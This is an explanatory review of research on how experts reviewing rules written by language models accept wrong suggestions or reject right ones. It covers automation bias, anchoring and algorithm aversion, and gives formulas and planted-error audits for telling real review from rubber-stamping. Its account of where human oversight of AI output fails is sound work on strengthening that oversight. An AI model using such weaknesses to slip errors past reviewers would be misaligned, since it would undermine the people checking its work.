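In this experiment, people did better with realistic content (90%) than with abstract shapes and colours (79%), but the abstract group did better on many tasks in the other experiments. More experienced users of Z made fewer errors. Vinter and colleagues conclude that trained readers make largely the same mistakes that psychologists had found in the general population with ordinary language.

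Their results also suggest that wording can matter. For example, the rule "if a missile's position differs from its target, the system reports a miss" is equivalent to "if the system reports a hit, the missile is at its target", because the system can only report a hit or a miss. The statistical model fitted to the experiment predicts that an expert who knows the system reported a hit would conclude that the missile is at its target 95.6% of the time with the first wording and 99.5% with the second. For a novice, it predicts about 79% and 97%. The researchers did not test these predictions on new readers.

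This doesn't necessarily contradict the lack of a format effect in the game, because Siu and colleagues changed how a specification looked but left its logic the same. Fixed patterns like the UWV templates may be easier still. In an experiment by Czepa, Amiri and colleagues, 215 participants wrote compliance rules correctly more often in a pattern-based language than in temporal logic. But the experiment tested writing rather than reading, and even a reader who understands each template can struggle with several at once. *Making Sense of Declarative Process Models* (2015) found that people reading process descriptions made of such constraints had difficulty with combinations, especially those that created hidden dependencies. The first eighteen rules at UWV contained such a dependency, the one about blocks on rejected claims.

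### Reading rules that a model could have written

Two more recent experiments more closely resemble the review of proposed rules. In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, Prasad, Austen and colleagues gave people an English description and several formal versions of it, some written by a language model. Participants could choose a version or answer that none was correct. Among those who only read the versions, 22% to 62% answered correctly for text patterns, depending on the pattern, and 40% to 46% did so for access policies, depending on the policy.

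Fifty readers judged four versions of a text pattern meant to accept only valid calendar dates. Only 26% recognised that all four were wrong. The most popular choice, with 19 votes, had the month lengths reversed, so it accepted 31 April and rejected 31 January. Testing either date would have revealed the error, but readers had to find it in a long string of digits and brackets. None of the 13 readers who said they regularly used such patterns got both this problem and the other hard one right. Judging concrete examples instead of only reading the versions improved accuracy on several problems.

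In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested how well people judge rules that a language model had definitely written. An assertion is a line of code stating something that must be true of a program's result every time it runs, so it counts as a rule here. The 86 participants, two thirds of them professional developers, each saw ten short Python functions, with a description and an assertion for every function. They judged whether each assertion was correct, assuming that the function was.

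They rejected 49% of the incorrect assertions (the catch rate) and 26% of the correct ones (the false-rejection rate). This isn't quite rubber-stamping, because they approved correct assertions more often than incorrect ones (74% against 51%). But if 100 of 1,000 proposed rules were wrong and reviewers performed at these rates, they would approve about 717 rules, 51 of them wrong. The share of wrong rules would fall only from 10% to about 7%, and the reviewers would reject 234 good rules.

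The largest gap came from a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. While 92% of people accepted the correct assertion, only 10% rejected the incorrect one. The incorrect assertion includes a check that a value occurs exactly once, which seems to rule out repeats. But the check counts occurrences in the result, and the repeats are in the first list. If the lists are 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion passes only if it returns two.

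The direction of the error varied. For a function that matches brackets, only 18% of readers accepted the correct assertion, while 82% rejected the incorrect one. Figures for single functions are rough because each assertion received only about 14 judgments on average, but some correct rules apparently look wrong to most readers.

Participants rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. The researchers found no evidence that experience made participants more accurate. Comments explaining the assertion in English did not help overall. When the comments left out one of the assertion's conditions, accuracy was 54%, compared with 63% with no comments. That difference may be due to chance, but people were significantly more confident with the incomplete comments. A reviewer who reads a model's plain-English summary of a rule could be misled in the same way.

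The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A current model would write fewer wrong ones, but its remaining errors may not be any easier to spot.

People find many errors in some settings. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) examines translations of mathematics problems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. An automated judge accepted about 97% of one program's translations, while human evaluators accepted only 60% to 70%. The evaluators evidently noticed many errors that the judge missed, although nobody knows how many they missed themselves.

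Kaufman and Murali offer two possible reasons why people accept so many wrong assertions. People may be inclined to accept what an AI system writes, or showing that a statement is wrong may take more effort than confirming that it is right. The response times fit the second explanation, since people spent an average of 123 seconds when they caught a wrong assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one.

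Another ten programmers thought aloud while judging five assertions each. When they considered an assertion wrong, they usually worked through an example that broke it (18 of 29 times), but in 14 of those 18 cases they already suspected a fault before trying the example. Reviewers may therefore never try an example that would expose a wrong rule if the rule doesn't first arouse their suspicion.

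## Why do reviewers accept wrong suggestions, and does expertise protect them?

Researchers in aviation and medicine have long studied why people don't question a machine's answers, and most of their explanations could also apply to proposed rules. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished misuse, which is relying on automation too much (here, approving a language model's wrong rules), from disuse, which is relying on it too little (rejecting its right ones).

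Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, conclude that automation bias persists with newer AI tools. They say it can arise when people overlook signs of an error or when they consider the machine's judgment better than their own. Its strength seems to vary with the task, the screen design and how accountable people are for the result.

### Limited attention and saved effort

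Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on people who supervise automated systems. They concluded that complacency occurs when people handle several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. An expert who reviews rules between other duties is in that position. They are likely to give more attention to an unanswered letter from a claimant than to a list of proposed rules, because the list already looks finished.

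Some of the best evidence for the role of attention comes from tracking where people look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on a radiology news site, describes an experiment in which an AI system failed to flag some breast cancers. With these misses, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39%. The readers also looked at the cancer cases less often and for less time, so part of the failure probably happened before they weighed any evidence. Similarly, if software attaches warnings to some draft rules, the warnings help with those drafts, but reviewers may only glance at the rest.

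People also save effort more or less deliberately. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people may rely on a model's output without checking it properly when a task demands more time and thought than they have. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that clinicians defer more when an answer is harder to verify. This is a problem for rule review, because approving a rule takes one click, while verifying it can mean reading the source, imagining unusual cases and checking the other rules on the list.

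Fluent writing may also lead reviewers to accept wrong suggestions. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that people can mistake a polished style for reliability, and language models write wrong rules as fluently as right ones. The effect is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no study that directly tested whether fluent text increases automation bias.

### Anchoring on the first answer

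Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. Researchers can measure the pull of a machine's advice if they know a person's own estimate *I*, the advice *A* and the person's final estimate *F*:

*F* = (1 − *w*) × *I* + *w* × *A*

The weight *w* is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to 28 pathology professionals, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI system's estimates visible. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the person's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55. For the half of the images that participants had only ten seconds to assess,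 the weights were almost equal (0.48 and 0.50).

Suppose a pathologist would have estimated 20% tumour cells without advice, the AI's estimate is 40%, and *w* is 0.44. The final estimate is then 0.56 × 20 + 0.44 × 40 = 28.8%. That is closer to the pathologist's own figure than to the AI's, but it is above the 25% minimum for one kind of DNA test. If the pathologist's own figure was right, the advice has led them to accept a sample with too few tumour cells for the test.

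This happened in 38 of the 560 assessments, or about 7%. In another 29, the AI moved people from the wrong side of the line to the right one. Rosbach and colleagues compare the 7% with the range of 6% to 11% that Goddard and colleagues reported in a 2012 review of clinical decision aids. These percentages count all assessments, including those in which the AI was right or the person was already wrong, so the share must be higher among the cases where wrong advice could do harm. But some of the 38 may be ordinary variation, since people who estimate the same image twice don't always give the same answer.

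Giving weight to advice can be sensible, because averaging two independent estimates often is. With the AI's help, the participants' average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. But they also moved towards the AI's figure when it was poor, though less strongly than when it was good.

Reviewers usually accept or reject a rule as a whole, so they can average their view with the model's only on the numbers in it. If a model proposes a deadline of 28 days, an expert who would have written 14 might "correct" it to 21. Reviewers of model-written rules also see the model's answer before they have worked out their own. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by Columbia's biomedical informatics department of research done there, reports that seeing the AI's answer first made people defer to it more, and that the effect was visible even among physicians.

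### Checking emissions figures

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested several of these explanations in one experiment. They asked 2,784 US crowd workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly read from company tables of greenhouse-gas emissions. Each screen showed a table and the AI's figure for a given year and scope (direct emissions, emissions from purchased electricity, or other indirect emissions), and the worker marked the figure correct or incorrect. The researchers had actually written all the figures by hand, imitating errors that language models had made on such tables.

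Everyone saw the same ten tables. The first three served to create an impression of the AI, and the researchers scored only the other seven, which had four wrong suggestions and three right ones. They varied three things independently, which made eight groups:

- **Effort:** half of the workers had to enter the correct value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong.
- **First impression:** the first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
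- **Pay:** half of the workers could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

How well people judged a suggestion depended heavily on what was wrong with it:

| Suggestion | Judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Wrong: the figure has a slip in its digits | 82% |
| Wrong: the figure belongs to another year or scope | about 77% |
| Wrong: the figure doesn't meet the definition | 31% |
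| Right, but only someone who knows two ways of counting Scope 2 emissions can tell | 21% |

Workers could find the first two kinds of error by comparing the suggestion with the table. To find the third, they had to apply a definition, though every screen showed the definitions at the bottom. Each percentage depends on very few of the ten tables, so the exact figures may reflect how hard those tables were. But the gap between 77% and 31% is large, and it fits what happens when people review rules. A reviewer can spot a wrong port number by looking, but has to know the subject to see that a correctly copied condition is the wrong one.

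The experiment's effort requirement is easy to misunderstand. According to the abstract, it "reduced human engagement and increased the tendency to accept incorrect suggestions". Workers who had to supply the correct value did mark fewer suggestions as wrong and miss more errors, but 68% of their answers were correct, compared with 66% in the group without the requirement.

Both results are possible because the workers objected less often to all suggestions, including right ones. As an invented example, suppose the requirement made people miss 3 more of every 100 wrong suggestions but wrongly reject 9 fewer of every 100 right ones. With four wrong and three right suggestions, accuracy would rise by (3 × 9 − 4 × 3) ÷ 7, or about 2 points, so two opposite changes like these could produce the observed difference. When Beck and colleagues also adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes and time,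 the requirement still reduced corrections but had no clear effect on accuracy.

So the extra work made people more reluctant to object, but no worse overall at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. Some may have looked for the correct value, found that it matched the AI's and changed their minds, which is what an organisation would want. Others may have let an error pass to avoid the search. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If one wrong benefit rule does more harm than several rejected good ones, making objections laborious is a bad idea even if overall accuracy doesn't fall.

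The bonus had no meaningful effect. It was small and hard to win, but no bonus can help people who don't know the definition. First impressions made no meaningful difference either. People who had seen three wrong suggestions were about as likely to accept the next ones as people who had seen three right ones.

Attitudes to AI mattered more, and Beck and colleagues call them the strongest predictor of performance. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had completed a survey on AI and automation. Those with more negative views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. However, the study did not assign attitudes at random, and the test favoured people who object, because marking all seven scored suggestions as wrong would have given 57% accuracy, compared with 43% for accepting them all.

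The same scepticism could look worse in a list with fewer errors. Suppose a sceptic catches 70% of wrong suggestions and rejects 40% of right ones, while an enthusiast catches 60% and rejects 33%. The sceptic is more accurate with the experiment's mix of right and wrong suggestions (66% against 63%), but the enthusiast is more accurate if only one suggestion in ten is wrong (66% against 61%). The sceptic catches more wrong suggestions in both cases, which may be what the organisation cares about most.

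The experiment had no group that read the tables without suggestions, so it can't show how many errors people missed because of automation bias and how many they would have missed anyway. The medical studies are more useful for separating the two, and for judging whether expertise protects reviewers.

### Radiologists with wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

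| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the AI suggested the right grade. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced group graded correctly more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still got more than half of the grades wrong. The inexperienced radiologists also followed suggestions that were too high significantly further than either of the other groups did.

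The 60-point difference in the inexperienced group's accuracy is between mammograms graded with right advice and those graded with wrong advice. Right advice presumably helped, so the radiologists' accuracy on these mammograms without advice would probably fall somewhere in between, and wrong advice probably lowered it by less than 60 points.

A smaller study has that missing baseline. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, dangerous bulges in blood vessels, in 20 brain scans. They read each scan once with AI markings and once without. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless structure as an aneurysm. The table shows how often readers rated those scans as unremarkable:

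| Readers' experience | Without AI | With the false marking |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The false markings didn't change the very experienced readers' total. The three groups were equally good without the AI, so experience apparently didn't help readers recognise a harmless scan, but it did help them keep to their judgment when the AI disagreed. With only nine readers, though, one unusually stubborn or trusting person could change a whole group's result.

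Rosbach and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern among pathologists. They measured reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate) and sorted participants into four levels of experience. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each level, so those with more than 15 years of experience scored about 0.18 lower than those with less than five. Participants who had been more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, but those who felt more confident when they could see the AI's estimate relied on it more.

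### Physicians with a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, is perhaps the medical experiment most relevant to proposed rules, because the advice came as written text from a language model. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

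Other physicians, who didn't know each participant's group, scored the answers. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

The effect of flawed advice was probably larger than the average, which covers all six cases even though only three had flawed advice. If the other three were unaffected, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, a summary service for doctors, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger still.

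The trial shows that physicians who have taken a course on AI can still be misled by flawed AI advice. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites an experiment with 223 healthcare professionals that did find such a drop. Correct AI advice made them far more likely to decide correctly, and incorrect advice lowered their accuracy below what people achieved without advice.

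Experts can judge the facts correctly and still follow bad advice about what to do. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists saw misleading risk estimates from a language model. In 19.4% of the cases they had graded correctly, they changed the patient's treatment plan to fit the model's estimate. They gave a wrong grade but chose the right plan in only 4.3% of evaluations. A rule reviewer might similarly understand a rule, know that it doesn't match the agency's work, and approve it anyway because they assume there was a good basis for the model's suggestion.

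Outside such experiments, the effects may be smaller. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly labelled as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of the cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment. A meta-analysis that Rosbach and colleagues cite found that wrong advice from clinical software made a wrong decision 26% more likely. This effect is much weaker than the one on mammograms, where the researchers had first given the radiologists ten reasons to trust the AI.

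Expertise offers partial protection, and that protection may not last. Bengio and colleagues describe a clinical study in which, after several months of working with AI, doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. Reviewing a model's suggestions could similarly cause experts to slowly lose some of the independent knowledge their organisation relies on.

### Trust and rare errors

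Reviewers can reasonably check a reliable source less closely than an unreliable one. This becomes a problem when a long run of correct suggestions has made them inattentive and the next one is wrong.

The evidence on how quickly people learn such trust is mixed. Beck and colleagues found that three early errors had no effect, and *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review of AI in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, cites a similar result for physicians. The order in which physicians saw right and wrong diagnoses did not affect how readily they accepted later ones. But Beck and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people relied more on a system, and made more errors, if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. A few suggestions in a row may be too few to show an effect. People who miss an early error also learn nothing from it unless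 someone points it out.

Reviewers could miss wrong suggestions because they are rare, even if they don't trust the model. In visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the related concern that radiologists may unconsciously change how readily they report a cancer if an AI system sorts examinations so that some lists contain more cancers than usual.

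It is much less certain that people also miss a larger share of wrong machine suggestions when those are rare. A test would have to show similar errors to similar reviewers and vary only how common the errors are. The experiments on emissions figures, mammograms and diagnoses didn't do this, and wrong suggestions were common in all of them: four of the seven scored figures, 12 of 40 mammogram grades and three of six sets of recommendations. If rarity does make people less watchful, these experiments understate the share of errors that reviewers would miss from a model that is rarely wrong.

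Reviewers would find it hard to stay watchful when errors are rare. Suppose that checking a rule properly takes ten minutes and catches half of the wrong ones. If one rule in ten is wrong, the reviewer finds one error per 200 minutes of checking, on average. If one in a hundred is wrong, finding an error takes 2,000 minutes, or more than 33 hours. Almost all of that work confirms rules the reviewer would have approved anyway, so a busy expert could reasonably decide to spend the time on something else.

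An organisation might not notice that its reviewer is catching a smaller share of errors, because the results could still improve. If 100 of 1,000 proposed rules are wrong and the reviewer catches 60, 40 wrong rules take effect. If a better model makes only 10 mistakes and a bored reviewer catches 2, only 8 take effect. The catch rate has fallen from 60% to 20%, but the organisation sees fewer problems because the model has improved. It would be dangerous to rely on that reviewer to catch a rare error with serious consequences.

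### Experts who reject good advice

Experts often reject correct advice, although the opposite mistake, automation bias, gets most of the attention. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment were reluctant to accept advice that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the advice was right. They crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI only 67 times out of 560.

Medical Economics, a trade magazine for physicians, reports that about 75% of studies on the subject find algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust and override a machine's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. The effect is strongest among highly trained experts. When an AI system performed better than people, adding a person to check its work made the results worse. The magazine also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that found teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI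 alone.

Experts may gain little from a good adviser. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians up to six written cases. Those who could use a language model reached a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources reached 74%, a difference that may be due to chance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. The physicians may have dismissed good answers, or they may never have seen them, because a doctor who asks a model a narrow question gets less out of it than one who pastes in the whole case. The second explanation does not apply to rule reviewers, who already have the full proposal on the screen.

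Reviewers are less likely to notice that they have rejected a good rule than that they have accepted a bad one. A wrong rule that takes effect may eventually produce complaints, but a rejected rule is never used, so reviewers don't see what it would have prevented. The developers who judged model-written assertions rejected about a quarter of the correct ones. The security specialists who refused to deploy most of the Snort rules may also have rejected some good ones.

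Beck and colleagues note that this aversion can arise when people see an algorithm fail, even if it outperforms humans overall. False alarms have a similar effect, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which studies whether language models themselves rely too much on security software. A reviewer who has just found an absurd rule may therefore reject the next few too quickly. However, early errors had no such effect in the emissions experiment, though the workers may not have noticed them.

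The mistake an expert makes probably depends on whether they already have an answer before they see the AI's suggestion. The pathologists had made their own estimates two weeks earlier and seldom changed sides. The radiologists grading mammograms saw the AI's suggestion from the start and often followed it. The two tasks also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. But it agrees with the other findings that people defer more when they are inexperienced, short of time or unable to verify the answer, and resist more when they are experienced and sure of their own view.

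The same reviewer can reject correct rules and accept wrong ones on a single list. An expert in unemployment benefits may reject a correct rule because it contradicts how the office has always worked, then approve a wrong one about a procedure they rarely see. Reviewers who are confident in their own judgment are more likely to reject good advice as well as bad, so a reviewer who often disagrees with the model may still be unable to tell its right rules from its wrong ones.

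### What carries over to rules

People catch visible errors much more often than errors of meaning, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to expert review. Crowd workers showed this gap with the definitions in front of them, and people reading formal rules had the same difficulty. Better knowledge of the subject should narrow the gap, as the specialist's rejection of the PostgreSQL rule suggests.

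The effects of saved effort and time pressure should also apply to rule review, and may be stronger there. A radiologist can recheck a suspicious area within seconds, while a reviewer who doubts a rule may have to search the law or open case files. Time pressure in an office also comes from the number of rules to review rather than a ten-second countdown, so it could last all day.

Experience may not protect people who review rules as it protected the radiologists, who were doing their everyday work with a suggestion added. An expert at a benefits agency has handled thousands of claims but may never have judged a general rule about them. Handling claims also doesn't teach someone what *Precedence* or "until" means in a formal language. Few reviewers will know both the work and the language, and even specialists in formal methods, who know the language, were often wrong about the routes in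 the capture-the-flag game.

Accountability could make real reviewers more careful than the participants in these experiments, who risked nothing by being wrong. But an official whose name is on a rule may also find it safer to approve the model's proposal than to explain an objection, particularly if the form requires a written reason only for rejections.

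## How can a working review be told apart from a rubber stamp?

An expert's signature on a rule shows that the expert approved it, but not whether they would have rejected it if it had been wrong. To find that out, an organisation has to look separately at how its reviewer treats wrong rules and right ones. Three quantities are enough to describe the result:

- *e* is the share of proposed rules that are wrong.
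- *h* is the catch rate, the share of wrong rules that the reviewer rejects or corrects.
- *f* is the false-rejection rate, the share of right rules that the reviewer rejects.

### What a review does to the share of wrong rules

The reviewer misses a share 1 − *h* of the wrong rules, so wrong rules that get through make up *e*(1 − *h*) of the original list. Right rules that get through make up (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*). The residual error share, the share of approved rules that are wrong, is the first amount divided by the sum of the two:

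residual error share = *e*(1 − *h*) ÷ [*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]

If *h* equals *f*, the factors 1 − *h* and 1 − *f* cancel, leaving *e* ÷ (*e* + 1 − *e*), which equals *e*. The review has then achieved nothing, because the approved rules are wrong as often as the drafts were.

A reviewer who approves everything gets this result, but a strict reviewer can get it too. Kaufman and Murali's participants, for example, rejected 82% of the incorrect assertions about the bracket-matching function and 82% of the correct ones. If *h* is lower than *f*, the approved list is worse than the drafts.

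Suppose now that two reviewers both reject 5% of right rules. One catches 80% of wrong rules and the other only 5%, so the second is a rubber stamp. The table shows what happens to 100 proposed rules:

| Share of drafts that are wrong | Catch rate | Rules approved | Residual error share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 80 | 5% |
| 20% | 5% | 95 | 20% |
| 2% | 80% | 93.5 | 0.4% |
| 2% | 5% | 95 | 2% |

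When a fifth of the drafts are wrong, the approval rates of 80% and 95% are far enough apart for a manager to notice. When only 2% are wrong, the rates are 93.5% and 95%, and an agency would need about 3,800 verdicts from each reviewer to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. Approval rates therefore become less useful for judging reviewers as models improve.

The good reviewer may even look worse. If 2% of drafts are wrong, this reviewer rejects 6.5 of every 100 rules, and 4.9 of those are correct. A manager who checked the rejections would find that three quarters were mistaken, and might well ask the reviewer to be less strict.

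Frequent agreement with a machine isn't proof of carelessness. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarises guidance from the ICO (the UK's data-protection regulator) and its European counterpart, which says reviewers should check a system's recommendations and not "routinely" apply them. A reviewer who followed this sensible advice and never made a mistake would still approve 98% of the drafts if 2% were wrong.

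The formula assumes that reviewers discard the rules they catch. If the good reviewer in the first row correctly repairs 8 of the 16 wrong rules they catch, 88 rules take effect and 4.5% of them are wrong. The formula also leaves out errors that reviewers add by repairing a rule badly or by making a right rule wrong.

A catch rate alone can also mislead, because a reviewer can raise it by rejecting more of everything. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) uses signal detection theory to separate how well a person can tell the two kinds of case apart (sensitivity) from how readily they give one answer rather than the other (the response criterion). The participants in Kaufman and Murali's experiment caught 49% of incorrect assertions and rejected 26% of correct ones. Under the theory's usual assumptions, people with the same sensitivity who were strict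 enough to reject half of the correct assertions would catch about 73% of the incorrect ones.

Whether the stricter reviewer is preferable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If 10% of the drafts were wrong, the stricter reviewer would lower the share of wrong rules left after review from about 7% to 6%, but the agency would lose half of its good rules instead of a quarter.

### What the nine specialists' verdicts can show

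Srinivasan and Menzies's nine specialists marked 47 of their 61 drafts valid, or 77%. Very different reviews of 100 drafts could produce that figure:

| Wrong drafts | Wrong drafts caught | Right drafts turned away | Approved | Residual error share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 3 | 77 | 6.5% |
| 25 | 6 | 17 | 77 | 25% |
| 5 | 4 | 19 | 77 | 1.3% |

The second row is a rubber stamp. To exclude it, Srinivasan and Menzies would need evidence about the specialists' verdicts on wrong drafts.

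The paper offers two kinds of evidence that the specialists did more than rubber-stamp. One is that they objected and gave reasons. They modified drafts on five of the nine lists, rejected a draft on another list, and said they were unsure on three. The specialist for a simulator of flight-software projects, which has 23 settings, confirmed only two rules and marked two others unsure. Someone just clicking through the list would probably not have done that.

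The other kind of evidence is how the rules performed. After the first verdicts, the specialists answered follow-up questions by e-mail, one at a time. Some were about why a configuration had done badly when the rules predicted it would do well. The exchange took each specialist 5 to 17 days and 6 to 10 e-mails. The researchers then finalised the lists of two to eight rules, and a language model used them to suggest starting points for an optimiser. The typical result was better than the same model's result without the rules on seven of the eight tasks, and equal on the eighth.

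A reasoned objection is good evidence that a specialist thought about that draft, but it isn't evidence about the 47 drafts they marked valid. Any wrong rules that got through unchanged are among those 47.

The researchers could have checked some drafts independently, because they had tables of recorded configurations and their measured results. For example, they could have compared the claim "more requirements change raises cost" with the table for that task. The draft about corrupted database pages would have needed a different test, since the PostgreSQL table records only one outcome.

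The study also has no run in which the model used the same drafts without review, which would have shown how much the specialists' changes contributed. The closest comparison is a method in which the model writes its own constraints and follows them unchecked. It reached the top statistical group on five of the eight tasks, against seven for the reviewed rules. But in that method the model wrote new constraints for every run, while the specialists' lists were short and stayed the same. Srinivasan and Menzies suggest that short lists are easier for a model to follow. If so, deleting a few rules at random might have brought part of the benefit.

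The reviewed rules did slightly better than their tie with EZR suggests. EZR, a simple optimiser that uses no language model, also reached the top group on seven tasks, but the rules' median result was better than EZR's on seven tasks and equal on the eighth. The gap could be small. On the flight-software task, the median distance from the ideal was 0.114 with the rules and 0.123 with EZR. The combination of model, rules and specialists therefore probably has some value, but the study can't show how much of it comes from the review.

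Performance looks like an especially poor measure of review in the task with two specialists. Both judged the same eight drafts about how software projects set priorities. One kept six and modified two, while the other kept six and was unsure about two. Their final lists differed, but the median result was the same with either list, so performance can't show whose verdicts were better.

### Errors planted on purpose

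Planting errors measures the catch rate more directly. Someone mixes rules known to be wrong into the real proposals and counts how many of the planted rules the reviewer rejects or corrects.

Airports have used this method for years. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that projects a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife onto the image of a real passenger's bag. The software records whether the security officer notices the threat and gives the officer feedback. At many European airports, officers who fall below a minimum hit rate have to retrain and pass a test before they may screen bags again. At the airport in the study, officers noticed 88% of the projected threats on average.

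That 88% is probably higher than the rate for real threats, because some of the projected ones are too easy to spot. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 of the images. The screeners considered 24% visibly flawed, for example because a weapon seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and 26% implausible as a scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. At least one of these faults appeared in 34% of the images. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats inside a bag.

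Riz à Porta and colleagues still consider the hit rate useful for comparing screeners, since those who detect more projected threats also do better in a certification test. An organisation that reviews rules could similarly use planted errors to compare two reviewers, or the same reviewer in different months. If a reviewer catches 80% of the planted errors, the organisation should be more cautious about concluding that the reviewer also catches 80% of the model's real errors.

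Planting a rule with an obvious error is a poor test of whether reviewers are checking carefully. If someone at a benefits agency invented a rule that no accepted claim may ever lead to a payment, any reviewer would reject it. A better method is to change one detail of a correct rule, as Habib and colleagues did when they broadened the data covered by 120 access rules. Wrong rules that the model itself wrote and that someone discovered later are better still. Planted rules also have to match the other drafts in wording and format, or reviewers will learn to recognise them by their style.

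Software must track the planted rules and withdraw every one after the reviewer's verdict. Otherwise, any that the reviewer misses would take effect, and a planted benefit rule could stop real payments.

Planted errors can also be used to test highly qualified reviewers. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about academic publishing, describes an experiment with peer reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Researchers took three papers that a journal had already accepted, inserted nine major and five minor errors, and sent them to more than 600 reviewers. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper. On average they found between 2.6 and 3 of the nine major errors, about a third, which nobody could have learned from the journal's acceptance rate.

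The result of such a test depends heavily on which errors go into it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks in which an AI agent wrote the code. In two of each participant's six tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied tests didn't detect. For example, the code for calculating a member's bill ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39%), but the rate for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%. A test with only one of these defects could therefore have made the same people look like good reviewers or rubber stamps, depending on which defect was chosen.

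Reviewers need a separate test for missing rules. An organisation could remove a necessary rule from a draft list and see whether the reviewer asks for it. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system found 71, and together the systems found 93. In all seven errors that no system found, Litvak had deleted information from a paper. The experiment involved no human reviewers, but people also find it hard to notice missing rules.

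Litvak names two further limits that apply equally to rule review. Nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers, and the experiment didn't count false alarms. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sorts a screener's decisions into four outcomes by whether there is a threat and whether the screener reports one. A screener who stopped every bag would have a perfect hit rate. So a test list also needs rules that several experts have carefully confirmed are right, to measure how many of those the reviewer rejects.

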